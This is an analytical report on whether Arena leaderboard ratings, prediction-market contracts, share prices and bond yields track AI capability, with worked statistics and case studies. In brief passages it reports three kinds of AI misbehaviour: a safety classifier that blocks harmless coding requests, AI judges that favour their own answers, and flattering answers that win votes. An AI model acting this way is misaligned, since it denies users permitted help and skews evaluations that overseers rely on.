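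LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), an update from the group that then ran the site, describes the group's struggle to find a *K* that kept ratings stable while letting new models climb quickly. The group settled on averaging the ratings over 1,000 random reorderings of the votes, which made them stable. But Elo can follow a changing competitor only because recent contests count for more, and shuffling removes that order, so Arena had in effect already given up on tracking change.

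On December 7, 2023, after collecting more than 130,000 votes, LMSYS announced that it was moving to the Bradley–Terry model. This method uses all the votes at once to find the strengths that make the observed results most likely. It gives each model one fixed strength, so old votes count as much as new ones. LMSYS said it preferred this to the chess practice of updating ratings one game at a time because Arena has a complete record of every contest and because most models, unlike chess players, stay the same after release. The new method also gave more accurate error ranges, since the old ones had been too wide.

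For near-even matches, the standard error of a Bradley–Terry rating is about 347/√*n* points after *n* votes. A model with 1,000 votes has a 95% range of about ±22 points, and one with 10,000 has about ±7. The table compares the two methods for a model whose strength suddenly changes.

| Method | Votes needed to correct half of the change | Standard deviation of the rating, in points |
|---|---|---|
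| Elo, *K* = 32 | 15 | 53 |
| Elo, *K* = 4 | 120 | 19 |
| Bradley–Terry, 1,000 votes before the change | 1,000 | 11 before the change |
| Bradley–Terry, 10,000 votes before the change | 10,000 | 3.5 before the change |

Elo with *K* = 4 is never more precise than a Bradley–Terry fit to about 350 votes, because older votes have little effect on the current rating. A Bradley–Terry rating keeps getting more precise as votes accumulate, but it also responds less to each new vote.

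Arena's published error ranges follow the formula quite closely. One version of the text leaderboard gave ±10 for a model with 4,273 votes and ±5 for one with 20,779, both of which match the formula after rounding. A model with 84,375 votes had a range of ±3, slightly wider than the predicted ±2.3. A wider range is expected because opponents' ratings are also uncertain and not every match is close.

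Arena scores also depend on how ties are counted. Arena treats a tie as half a win and half a loss, and almost a quarter of the leading models' votes seem to have been ties. When Arena excluded ties from the same leaderboard, the top model's score rose from 1526 to 1550 and its range widened from ±10 to ±13.

### How many votes it takes to see an improvement

Large improvements show up quickly in arena ratings, but a modest advance by a new leader takes much longer to confirm. If two models have the same number of votes, each needs about 370 for a 50-point gap to be statistically significant at the 95% level. A 10-point gap takes about 9,200 votes each, and a 5-point gap about 37,000.

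Arena uses an even stricter standard when it reports ties in rank. Since November 2025, it has given each model a single rank based on its score, along with a "rank spread". A model's best rank in the spread is one plus the number of models whose whole error range lies above its own. Its worst rank is one plus the number of other models whose range reaches above the bottom of its own. The leader at 1526±10 had a spread from first to third, because two other models' ranges reached above 1516. Two models 10 points apart need about 18,500 votes each before their ranges stop overlapping.

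Uneven vote counts can also distort ratings. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes a study in which Bradley–Terry was accurate only when models had equal numbers of comparisons, and could otherwise make a newer model look too strong. The study found the most consistent results with Glicko, a system from competitive gaming that tracks the uncertainty of each rating and adjusts the rating more when that uncertainty is large. Arena kept Bradley–Terry, but in July 2025 it introduced a weighting that reduces the influence of frequently occurring pairings. This makes the scores more representative but widens their error ranges. The weighting does not favour recent votes, so it does not solve the problem of rating a model that changes.

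### When the model behind the name changes

Suppose a developer replaces a model that has 5,000 votes with a version 60 points stronger, under the same name. After 1,000 new votes, one vote in six comes from comparisons with the new version, so the rating has risen by about 10 points. The published range would be about ±9, even though the model's true strength is 50 points above the rating. The rating would take 45,000 new votes to cover nine-tenths of the change, compared with about 400 under Elo with *K* = 4.

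On June 27, 2023, OpenAI switched GPT-4 users from a March version to a June version, and Arena initially combined the votes for both. When LMSYS separated them, the March version had a rating of 1201 and the June version 1152, so the March version should win 57% of contests between them. LMSYS considered that Arena's users might have changed over the summer, and that the retired March version had never faced the newest models. It put the March version back on the site, where it still performed well in 1,000 new votes. This makes it more likely that users really preferred the March version, although a model that users like less is not necessarily less capable. Arena now tries to list each version separately, but LMSYS warned that companies can change the models they host without notice.

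Claude Fable 5 is a harder case because it returned under the same name with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released the model on June 9, 2026, and three days later the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests for dangerous cybersecurity work. When the classifier blocks a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

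If Arena offered the product in its standard form, users who voted for "Claude Fable 5" in July might therefore have been judging Opus 4.8 more often than users who voted in June. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* calls any score measured with the classifiers on "a moving target", since Anthropic can adjust them at any time. Testing with the classifiers off would not solve the problem, because the score would then describe a system the public cannot use.

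Arena (2026) reopened voting on Fable 5 on July 1. On July 12, it recalculated the model's scores on the coding, vision, document and search boards using only votes cast since July 1. This removed the older votes at once, whereas pooling them with new votes would have reduced their influence only gradually. But the smaller sample makes the scores less precise, with a margin of error of about ±15 points if a board had collected 2,000 new votes. The changelog does not list the Text Arena among the recalculated boards or give scores from before and after the recalculation, so the effect of the new safeguards on votes is unknown.

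The suspension also showed that a leaderboard can rank a model that people cannot use. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) requires a model to stay accessible for at least 30 days after launch or lose its place on the leaderboard. Yet Arena added Fable 5 to the search board on June 15, three days after Anthropic had suspended it. Ordinary users could not try the model for the first 16 days it was ranked there.

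### How soon a new model appears

For a new model, the delay is shorter and easier to measure. The table gives the number of days from a model's release to its appearance on four Arena boards, according to the changelog. Epoch AI gives the release dates of Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Fable 5. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) confirm September 1 as the release date of Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-5.5 had results on fixed benchmarks in The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) on April 23, so its delays, counted from that date, are minimums. For the other three models, the count starts from the date in the version name, which may be earlier than the public release.

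| Model | Starting date (2026) | Coding | Text | Vision | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 5 | 1 | 1 | 54 | 21 |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | February 10 | – | 11 | 15 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 16 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 11 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 23 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen3.7 Max | May 17 | 8 | – | – | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | August 13 | 1 | 6 | – | – |
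| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 1 | 1 | 1 | 12 | 42 |

Arena's delay varies by board, so any measure of it has to specify the board. The median delay is one day on the Text Arena and 11 days on the search board. All four Claude models reached the Text Arena the day after release, but the sample is too small and too uneven to compare developers. GPT-6 Astra, whose release date is not in the table's sources, shows a similar spread between boards. It reached the web development board on September 5, the board for agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools) on September 8, the Text Arena on September 11 and the search board on October 13.

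A one-day delay is surprisingly short, because Arena requires at least 1,000 votes, and typically more, before it lists a model. messengerbot.app's *Chatbot Arena Explained* put the Text Arena's total at 5,781,909 votes on April 11, and Arena's own site showed 9,241,799 on November 22. That is about 15,400 votes a day, or somewhat fewer without the older votes that Arena added between those dates. If 100 models shared the contests equally, each would take part in about 300 a day. But Arena shows new models more often. An earlier version of LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* gave them five times the normal weight until they had 3,000 votes. At that weight, a new model would collect about 1,500 votes a day.

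On these assumptions, 1,000 votes take about 16 hours, which fits the timing for Claude Fable 5.1. Arena (2026) invited votes on it on September 1, and the changelog lists its text score on September 2. Narrowing the range to ±7 takes about 10,000 votes. Under the same policy, top-ten models got three times the normal weight after their first 3,000 votes, so a top-ten model would need about ten days to reach 10,000, and any other model about three and a half weeks. The number of active models is a guess, but whatever the exact number, a new model can get a rating within a day and needs much longer to be ranked reliably among close rivals.

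Some scores are ready even sooner because developers can test unreleased models on Arena under code names, which also lets them influence the rankings. GPT-5 appeared on three boards on August 7, 2025, the day of its release. Since September 2025, Arena has marked a score as "preliminary" if it relies on votes from before the model's release, until enough new votes come in. When a model is tested before release, Arena and the developer know how users rate it before the public does. The leaderboard normally lists only public models, so a model that its developer keeps internal would not appear there, however quickly votes are collected.

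### Predicting votes before people cast them

On July 30, 2026, Arena (2026) introduced AutoEval, which gives a new model a provisional score without waiting for people to vote on it. It relies on a reward model, an AI system trained on millions of past Arena votes to predict which answers people will prefer. The reward model gives each answer a single number, and a higher number means users are more likely to choose that answer.

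1. **Sampling.** Arena selects real prompts from recent contests, along with the answers two models gave.
2. **Generation.** The new model answers the same prompts, and its answer replaces one of the original two.
3. **Predicted vote.** The reward model scores both answers and converts the difference into a probability. If the new model's answer scores 2.0 and its rival's 1.5, the predicted chance of winning is 62%, and the new model receives 0.62 of a win.
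4. **Score.** Arena adds these fractional votes to the human votes on all the other models and calculates the rating in the usual way.

The result takes less than an hour to produce and is labelled "AutoEval" until enough people have voted. This removes most of the delay in estimating a rating, but Arena still needs access to the new model.

To test AutoEval, Arena trained a reward model on votes up to the end of April 2026 and used it to rate models released later. These ratings had a rank correlation above 0.98 with the scores from human votes, where 1 would mean an identical order. In head-to-head comparisons among more than 40 models, AutoEval rated the better model higher over 90% of the time when the true gap exceeded 10 points, and every time when it exceeded 15.

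These figures are good, but the correlation is weak evidence that AutoEval orders the top models correctly, because a list that mixes strong and weak models is easy to put in roughly the right order. On November 22, only 7 points separated the first two models on the Text Arena, a gap in the range where Arena reports less than 90% accuracy or gives no figure. AutoEval can probably place a model in the leading group within an hour, but it may take days of human voting to show whether the model is first.

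A more basic limitation is that AutoEval is trained on past votes. Generating a million predicted votes would almost eliminate random error, but if the reward model wrongly predicts how people will react to a new kind of answer, the same mistake will affect every vote. Arena calls human preferences "a moving target", since expectations change as models improve. Its test covered at most the three months between the end of the training data and the launch of AutoEval. The test is good evidence that AutoEval works for ordinary successors to existing models, but much weaker evidence that it works for a model with an ability its predecessors lacked entirely, which is when an early warning would matter most.

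A general chatbot would probably be a worse judge than Arena's text reward model, which predicted human choices 8–10% more accurately than leading chatbots did. In September, Arena (2026) also found that AI judges chose their own answers 70% more often than people chose them.

### Adjusting for style

People may vote for an answer because it is longer, or because headings and lists make it look well organised. Style control tries to separate this effect from the quality of the content. It adds measures of length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry model:

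log-odds that A beats B = strength_A − strength_B + *β* × (style_A − style_B).

The fit estimates the strengths and *β*, the effect of style, from all the votes together. Suppose model A beats model B 60% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 70 points. If A's answers are typically longer and the fit estimates that the extra length is worth 40 points, style control reduces A's lead to 30. A's expected win rate is then 54% when the two answers are the same length.

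The style adjustment can remove too much or too little. If an answer is longer because it covers something the other one missed, the adjustment attributes part of that real advantage to style. Flattery or a confident tone can win votes without affecting length or formatting, so the adjustment misses them. The right adjustment also varies between tasks. In August 2025, Arena switched its search board to ordinary Bradley–Terry by default after noticing that style had different effects there.

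Arena corrects for other biases in the same way. Since May 2026, it has counted votes from contests that it inserts into some ordinary one-to-one chats. In these contests, users favoured the answer on the left, and a model had an advantage if a model from the same company had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term to the formula for each bias. It also said it would gradually add such votes from March to May, so some scores could shift without any change to the models.

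### When preference stops tracking capability

Adjusting ratings for style cannot help users recognise errors they are unable to check. In July 2026, Arena tried to measure factual accuracy directly. It sampled about 170,000 contests, extracted more than two million factual claims from the answers and used AI search agents to estimate whether each was true. It then fitted ratings to a mixture of human votes and factual accuracy, with a default weight of 25% on accuracy. Most of the models that ranked highest on human preference lost points as that weight increased.

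Preference and accuracy were only weakly correlated, and Arena described the two as "largely orthogonal". A long answer full of facts can look thorough and win the vote while containing more mistakes. Factual accuracy isn't a full measure of capability either, because a model can score well by avoiding claims without helping anyone, and automated fact-checkers also make mistakes. Still, the study shows that voters often fail to reward accuracy, which is an important part of a good answer.

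Everyday requests may also be too easy to separate the strongest models. If two models both write a good birthday message, a vote between them reflects only a preference in style. Arena therefore builds some leaderboards from harder prompts. Its Expert leaderboard, launched in November 2025, uses the 5.5% of prompts that demand the most specialised reasoning, and Arena says it separates models more clearly.

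On the coding board, where users can try out the result, Claude Fable 5 scored 1665 two days after its release, against 1567 for the previous leader, Claude Opus 4.7 (Doroshenko 2026, in *AI Benchmark Digest*). A 98-point lead means winning about 64% of contests. Five months later, on the Text Arena, Fable 5 was only 3 points above the Claude Opus model in tenth place. The comparison is only suggestive because the rivals and dates differ, but it fits the idea that people vote more decisively when they can see whether something works.

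An arena rating sometimes misses an improvement because of how it is calculated. Arena's agent board uses signals from users' sessions. One of these, steerability, originally recorded whether a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it, so a model got no credit for making few mistakes. The newest frontier models needed fewer corrections, but the score did not reflect this until Arena changed the calculation on September 30, 2026.

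User preferences on the Text Arena have clearly diverged from capability. On November 22, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, was rated 1,503, while Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.2 were both rated 1,502. On the ECI, however, Opus 4.6 scores about 156 and Fable 5.1 scored 166 in October, a gap equal to roughly nine months of progress at the frontier's recent pace. Fable's safeguards may explain part of the missing Arena gain, because they can substitute an answer from a weaker model, which can lose a vote. Even so, more votes would only confirm that users like the models' answers about equally.

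## What does a bet on the best AI model actually forecast?

Most contracts on the "best AI model" pay out based on a single reading of Arena's text leaderboard, which rates Claude Opus 4.6 level with two much more capable successors. Each contract's terms specify which figure counts and when it is read, and small differences in wording can change who gets paid.

### The terms of two contracts

Polymarket's largest contracts on the best AI model are bets on which company owns it. Its contract *Best AI model on August 31?*, from August 2026, covered individual models instead, as does *TOPMODEL* on Kalshi, an exchange with a US federal licence.

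| Clause | Polymarket, August 31, 2026 | Kalshi |
|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard | Arena's text board, all prompts | Arena's board, under its old name |
| Column | Rank | Rank (UB) |
| Style control | Off | No rule |
| Time of check (US Eastern) | Noon | 10 a.m. |
| Ties | Higher unrounded score, then alphabetical order | Higher score, then more votes, then earlier release |
| AutoEval scores | Do not count | No rule |
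| Models without a contract | Fall under "Other" | No contract pays |
| Missing page | Wait for its return; if it never returns, "Other" wins | Kalshi may determine the payouts |

Kalshi's terms don't mention style control, but the broker Robinhood, in *Best AI this week*, tells traders to switch it off for a contract with the same tie rules. Both exchanges therefore use ratings that still include any advantage from long or heavily formatted answers. Arena turns style control on by default, and a second Polymarket contract, reproduced in Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?*, used that default view in December 2025. Google won both versions that month.

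Rank (UB) is the best rank in a model's rank spread, so several models with overlapping error ranges can tie for first place. The model with the highest score is always among them, because no other model's range can lie wholly above its own. Score is also the first tie-break, so the top-scoring model wins however small its lead. A one-point lead pays as much as a 50-point lead, although Arena would need about 900,000 votes on each model to confirm a lead of one point.

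Polymarket's contract excludes AutoEval's provisional scores, which are Arena's fastest signal. The contract opened on August 14, two weeks after Arena introduced those scores. If a developer had released a far better model on the morning of August 31, AutoEval could have ranked it first within an hour, but the contract would still have paid out on a model with enough human votes.

Exchanges also change their terms. The August contract would have paid "Other" if Arena's page had permanently disappeared, but the contract for the end of 2026, as reproduced by Struct, would use another source in that case. A year earlier, Polymarket used the score column instead of the rank column, according to Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of August?*.

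A bet on a model can lose when a bet on its developer wins. At one point, traders in Kalshi's August market gave claude-opus-5-high a 53% chance and claude-opus-5-max 45%. These are two settings of the same model, so traders were betting almost entirely on which setting Arena's users would prefer. The "max" version won, according to DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026). In July, September and October, none of the models Kalshi had listed came first, so every contract lost.

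### Certain about capability, betting on something else

Suppose a developer has finished model A, and every trader is certain that it is more capable than model B, which leads the board. A contract settles in three weeks. Traders see a 70% chance that A won't have a ranking by then, in which case B wins. If A does get a ranking, they see a one-in-three chance that users will still prefer B's answers. The probability that B wins is

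0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.8.

If no third model can win, B should therefore trade at 80 cents and A at 20. A trader who buys A because it is the better model pays 20 cents for a contract worth 20 cents on average.

If the developer then announces that A will be released tomorrow, in time to be ranked, B's price should fall to 33 cents, although nobody has learned anything new about either model's capability. If leaked results from a secret test instead show that A is even stronger than traders thought, B should stay at 80 cents unless the news changes what they expect about the release date or the votes.

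Traders can therefore anticipate a rating by weeks, because they can bet on an expected release before anyone has voted on it. But they cannot correct the rating's faults, because they profit by predicting how Arena's users will vote, even if those users reward attractive formatting or overlook factual errors.

### How a price forms

On Kalshi, one trader (the maker) posts an offer and another (the taker) accepts it. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) gives an example from a contract on US inflation. Traders could buy "Yes" for 32 cents or "No" for 72 cents. Buying "No" at 72 is the same as selling "Yes" at 28, so the offers implied a probability between 28% and 32%. Kalshi's site displayed 28%, the price of the last trade. Anyone who thought the true chance was 50% would have bought "Yes", using up the cheapest offers and raising the price.

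The price of a bet need not equal traders' average belief about how likely it is to pay out. Bürgi and colleagues cite a model by Manski in which traders stake all their wealth, so a price of *p* is compatible with an average belief anywhere from *p*² to 2*p* − *p*². A price of 60 cents, for example, is compatible with an average belief between 36% and 84%. The price does equal the average belief under some other assumptions about how much traders stake.

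*Gamblers now bet on AI models like racehorses* (Raab, 2025), a Wall Street Journal story from August 2025, put that month's trading on AI prediction markets at around $20 million. Bettors looked for clues on social media, ranking sites and obscure internet forums. Developers test unreleased models on Arena under code names, which gives bettors clues to look for, and leaks about a delayed launch can matter as much as leaks about quality. Kalshi's contract on coding models prohibits people with material non-public information from trading, according to Solflare's *Which AI company will have the best coding model*, so in principle the people who know most about unreleased models cannot bet on them.

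Some traders profit by reading the settlement source more carefully than others. Raab reports that in early August Foster McCoy, a day trader, noticed people misreading a ranking site that seemed to favour GPT-5. They may have been misled by the leaderboard's default view, which had style control on, while Polymarket's contract used the view with it off. McCoy put $4,500 on Google's Gemini and made $10,000 within hours. If that was his whole stake, he must have paid less than 31 cents per contract, because none can be worth more than a dollar. Google won that month's market.

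That trade is hard to reconcile with a Kalshi spokesperson's description of its markets as "extremely efficient", quoted in PYMNTS's *AI Model Betting Is the New Fantasy Football* (2025). Exchanges can also disagree, as on August 28, 2025, when Google's chance of leading at the end of the year was 58% on Kalshi and 66% on Polymarket. Differences in contract terms could explain part of that gap.

### Sixty cents against 35%

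A contract that settles on a benchmark score does not depend on users' taste. Kalshi's *CODINGMODEL* pays according to which company has the highest Coding Average on LiveBench at 10 a.m. Eastern on the chosen date. LiveBench regularly rewrites its questions so that models cannot memorise the answers. Tied companies split the $1 payout, so a three-way tie pays 33 cents on each.

*AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (商傳媒, August 27, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, compared the price of the year-end contract with the forecasts of a panel of eight. The contract on Anthropic was trading near 60 cents, but the panel's median forecast gave Anthropic 35.0% and OpenAI 36.7%. The report calls the panel members experts from different fields but doesn't name them or whoever convened them. Its term for the group, "AI評審團", could even mean a panel of AI models. The panel's forecast therefore deserves much less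 weight than one from named forecasters with a known record.

Claude Fable 5 led the benchmark with 85.99, about two points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI held four of the top six places and four months remained. Seven of the eight panel members thought the most likely upset was a new OpenAI model in its Codex line, which specialises in coding. The panel also gave a 9.5% chance that a company without a Kalshi contract would win, in which case all nine contracts would pay nothing. One such company, Abacus.AI, already had the fifth-best model.

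If the panel was right, a trader could have bought "No" on Anthropic for about 40 cents and had a 65% chance of receiving a dollar, an average profit of about 60% before fees. Either traders disagreed with the panel, or too few of them knew or cared enough to correct the price. The gap also doesn't have to mean that most traders were much more confident than the panel, because Manski's model allows average beliefs almost as low as 35% at that price.

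Anthropic's price had risen since the spring. In March it was 49%, while Octagon AI, which publishes model-based estimates for prediction markets, put the company's chance at 37.2%. By June the price had reached 62%, according to Solflare. In the previous year's contest, Robinhood's *Which AI company will have the best coding model* showed OpenAI as the favourite at 72 cents in mid-December. OpenAI won Polymarket's version, according to Accrue's *Which company will have the best AI model for coding*.

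The contract settles on December 31. The August figures are now a poor guide to the result because Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2, and OpenAI has released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. The panel had expected such releases to reshape the contest. Even the result will be weak evidence about who forecast better, because it would take many such contests to tell skill from luck. The Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower is better. If Anthropic wins, the market scores 0.16 and the panel 0.42. If it loses, the market scores 0.36 and the panel 0.12.

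### How accurate are these prices?

No published study appears to measure separately how accurate contracts on AI leaderboards are, at any time before settlement. There are also few results to study. DeFi Rate lists 15 monthly winners on Polymarket from August 2025 to October 2026. With 15 independent forecasts of 70%, the share that came true would have a standard error of 12 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish a good market from a mediocre one.

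The list does provide a useful baseline. Google won the first six months, Anthropic the next eight and Google the last. Anyone who named the previous month's winner would have been right 12 times out of 14, so a market adds information mainly when it predicts a change. Polymarket did so in October 2026. 吳 (2026), in *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場*, reported on October 13 that it gave Google a 70% chance and Anthropic, September's winner, 23%. Google won, but one correct forecast at 70% is weak evidence that the market is accurate.

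There is much better evidence on prediction markets in general. Bürgi and colleagues examined 46,282 Kalshi contracts from 2021 to April 2025, using prices from up to ten days before each market closed. The average error in these prices shrank every day and dropped sharply on the last day. Contracts on a leaderboard probably follow the same pattern, because by the last day traders can see the current ranking and few new models can still collect enough votes.

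Their data also show a favourite–longshot bias, meaning cheap contracts win less often than their prices imply and expensive ones slightly more often. Buyers of contracts costing less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money. The line they fitted to all the data implies that a 5-cent contract wins about 3.4% of the time, a 60-cent contract about 60% and a 95-cent contract about 96.5%. If AI contracts behave similarly, a 3-cent price for a small company probably overstates its chance of winning, but the favourite's price needs little correction.

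This correction may not carry over to AI contracts. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) found that the meaning of a price depends on the subject, the time left and the size of trades. Prices for political events were persistently too close to 50%, while prices for near-term weather were too far from it. Nobody has established which pattern AI contracts follow.

For longer periods, Asterisk (2026) examined prices 7, 30 and 90 days before settlement for 5,703 Kalshi and Polymarket contracts that its author judged potentially useful. Among markets open for at least 90 days, those with more trading were more accurate. Trading and accuracy had no statistically significant relationship in shorter markets, which would include most monthly AI contracts. Accuracy improved until early 2025 and has not improved since. The author runs an AI forecasting company that competes with prediction markets, but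 says he has long supported them.

Elections allow prediction markets to be compared with other forecasting methods. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) found that every market-based forecast of the national presidential race was more accurate than every model based on polls. Markets on individual House districts, which ran for only six days on Kalshi and attracted little money, did worse. The larger markets on which party would control the House were also an exception, since a trader who followed the forecast of the polling site FiveThirtyEight would have earned 32 cents per dollar against Kalshi and 40 against Polymarket.

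A high trading total does not guarantee that many people have thought about the leading price. In the December 2025 contract with style control on, more than half of the $2.4 million in trading was on Mistral, Z.ai and Moonshot, all of which lost. Google, the winner, accounted for $147,000. Trading in the main monthly contract has also fallen, from $36.3 million in December 2025 to $4.2 million in October 2026.

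### Do these markets tell anyone anything useful?

Asterisk argues that AI markets are too poor to help anyone choose a supplier or a policy. Weekly contracts cover too short a period for most decisions, and Arena measures votes instead of performance on objective tasks. The author thinks the exchanges list these contracts to serve bettors and that any useful information is incidental.

One reply is that the contracts are at fault and exchanges can improve them. The LiveBench contract already uses test scores instead of votes and runs for months. Asterisk itself accepts that people want information about emerging technology and that better markets could develop. A second reply is that even a flawed rating matters if customers and journalists follow it, so forecasting it early has some value. In mid-October, Polymarket's prices gave them more than two weeks' notice of a probable change in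 first place.

The objection is still largely right about regulation, and better tests alone would not change that. A contract on which developer comes first forecasts a ranking, but a regulator needs to know how capable the models will be. If every leading developer doubled its pace of progress tomorrow, the odds of each coming first might not change. A more useful contract would pay out if any model scored above 170 on the Epoch Capabilities Index by a given date. Its price would directly estimate when a legal threshold on that index was likely to apply.

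Even that contract would cover only models that outsiders can test. A contract on internal models would need a public record to settle it, such as the internal benchmark scores that Charnock and colleagues want developers to report.

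## Do share prices, bond yields and expert forecasts track capability?

Share and bond prices can in principle respond to any news about AI, including rumours about models that outsiders cannot test, because they don't depend on a leaderboard to settle them. But capability is only one influence on these prices. A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn, and a government bond's price reflects what they expect of the whole economy. Economists try to isolate the effect of a model launch with an event study, which compares prices around the launch with what they would probably have been without it.

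### How an event study works

The expected return is the gain or loss a share would probably have made anyway. The usual method, called the market model, estimates it from an earlier period as

expected return = α + β × market return,

where α is the share's own drift and β its sensitivity to the whole market. If α is zero and β is 1.2, a day on which the market gains 1% should bring the share 1.2%. If the share gains 3% instead, the extra 1.8 percentage points are its abnormal return. Researchers add up the abnormal returns over an event window, which usually starts shortly before the launch to catch leaks and ends some days later to catch slow reactions.

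A longer window also includes more unrelated news. If such news moves a share price by 1.5% on a typical day, the typical move over 13 trading days is about 5.4%. A single launch would then have to move the price by more than 10% to be distinguishable from chance, and few launches could move the share price of a company as large as Google that much. Averaging over many launches reduces the noise, but we then learn little about any one model.

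Even a perfectly measured abnormal return shows only how much a launch surprised investors. If a company would be worth $100 billion without a strong new model and $110 billion with one, investors who are 90% sure the model is coming will already value the company at $109 billion. The launch would then raise its value by less than 1%, while a cancellation would lower it by about 8%. The share price may therefore not move after the launch of a great model that everyone expected, and it may rise after the launch of a mediocre one if investors had feared worse.

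### Launches and share prices

In *Do OpenAI's Activities Affect Big Tech?*, Terada (2025) found that ChatGPT's release in November 2022 had no statistically significant effect on the shares of Google's parent Alphabet, Apple, Meta, Amazon or Microsoft. Microsoft's investments in OpenAI had no clear effect either. But Microsoft's shares rose when it built OpenAI's technology into its Bing search engine and Edge browser, and Apple's rose when it built the technology into iOS. Investors apparently responded more to a way of getting the technology to customers than to the technology itself. Share prices are noisy enough that a small effect of ChatGPT's release could have gone undetected, but anyone relying on these prices to detect advances in AI would have missed a launch that drew worldwide attention.

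Synopticon Research's *Do Benchmark Breakthroughs Actually Matter?* (2026) tested a much larger set of events, the 392 times a model set a new benchmark record between February 2023 and March 2026. It measured abnormal returns from two trading days before each record to ten days after. The summary says markets "don't care", but the results table marks the returns for all four companies as significant. The average was +2.4% for Google and −1.3% for OpenAI, for which the study used Microsoft's shares.

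Neither the summary nor the table is reliable, because the study counts each benchmark record as a separate event, even when one launch sets many records. The four events for Microsoft's own models all have exactly the same return, so they are probably one launch counted four times. OpenAI's 169 records give a t-statistic (the average divided by its standard error) of −3.7, well beyond the usual cut-off of about 2. If those records came from 15 launches, the t-statistic would shrink to about −1.1, which chance could easily produce.

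Share prices sometimes react strongly to AI news, as they did in January 2025 and March 2026, but even a large move has several possible causes. If a rival gives away an equally capable model, a developer's expected profits fall even though frontier capability has not declined. Higher interest rates or doubts about spending on data centres can also lower AI share prices while the models improve.

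### What happened to bond yields

US government bonds pay fixed sums whatever happens to any AI company, so their prices show more directly how investors value money in the future. A bond's yield is the annual return to someone who buys it at today's price and holds it until it is repaid. When more people want the bond, its price rises and its yield falls.

In economic theory, AI could push bond yields either way. People who expect to be much richer in future have less reason to save, and so do people who fear that AI will kill everyone. Both beliefs should raise yields. Greater uncertainty about future income should lower them, because people then save more as a precaution.

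In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025, revised July 2026), Andrews and Farboodi examined bond yields around 30 model release dates from November 2022 to December 2025. They chose releases from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI because these developers appeared most consistently near the top of Arena's leaderboard. Yields fell around the releases, on average by more than 0.1 percentage points for some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. A fall of 0.1 percentage points raises the price of a ten-year bond that pays everything at the end by about 1%.

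The fall began 10 to 15 trading days before release. Leaks could explain this, since some outsiders had early access. METR, for example, received a version of GPT-4.5 a week before the public did.

To check whether chance could explain the result, Andrews and Farboodi drew random dates 5,000 times, keeping the number in each calendar year the same, and counted how often the random dates produced equally large movements. In a second test, they kept the release dates but shifted the yield data forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. They had to leave releases after July 7, 2025 out of that test.

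They also split the releases using Metaculus, a site where people forecast future events. They classed a release as "faster" news about progress if the median forecast date for the first general AI system moved earlier around that release, and as "slower" news otherwise. The table gives the p-values, the probability of a result at least this extreme if releases had no effect on yields. The p-values are adjusted for testing many bonds at once.

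| Releases | Test | 15 trading days each side | 30 trading days each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | Random dates | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All 30 | Shifted yields | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 "faster" | Random dates | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| 17 "faster" | Shifted yields | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 "slower" | Random dates | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| 13 "slower" | Shifted yields | 1.000 | 1.000 |

By the usual significance threshold of 0.05, the evidence is fairly good for "faster" releases in the shorter window and weak for all releases in the longer one. The "faster" result kept its direction when the researchers dropped any one, two or three dates, though some omissions made it statistically insignificant. For long-term bonds, it also held when they drew the random dates only from days with Federal Reserve meetings, inflation reports or other events that often move bond prices.

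The crowded calendar is harder to deal with. Sixteen of the 30 dates fall in 2025, so a typical trading day that year fell within about four of the longer windows. The researchers used a regression to divide each day's movement among the nearby releases, but this works fully only if every release has the same effect. Other AI news could also have moved both bond yields and the Metaculus forecast in the same weeks, and the researchers would have attributed those movements to the release.

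### What were bond investors thinking?

In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, an average release lowered either expected annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points or the yearly probability of an extreme outcome (a disaster or a world of unlimited plenty) by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the first figure adds up to almost 1.5 points of annual growth. Such a large fall in investors' growth expectations seems implausible during an AI boom, and the researchers themselves call the estimates surprisingly large.

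They discuss three other explanations. AI may enrich people who own shares while threatening the incomes of those who buy safe bonds, making bond buyers more cautious even as the economy grows. It may also enrich wealthy households, which save much of what they gain. Finally, faster growth may improve the government's finances and make its debt safer, but this explanation has the least support because the cost of insuring against a US government default showed no strong pattern around the releases.

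None of these readily explains why yields fell after "faster" news but did not rise after "slower" news. The "slower" releases may not have been bad news. Another Metaculus forecast, the probability of human-level AI before 2040, still rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around them, compared with 1.3 around the "faster" releases.

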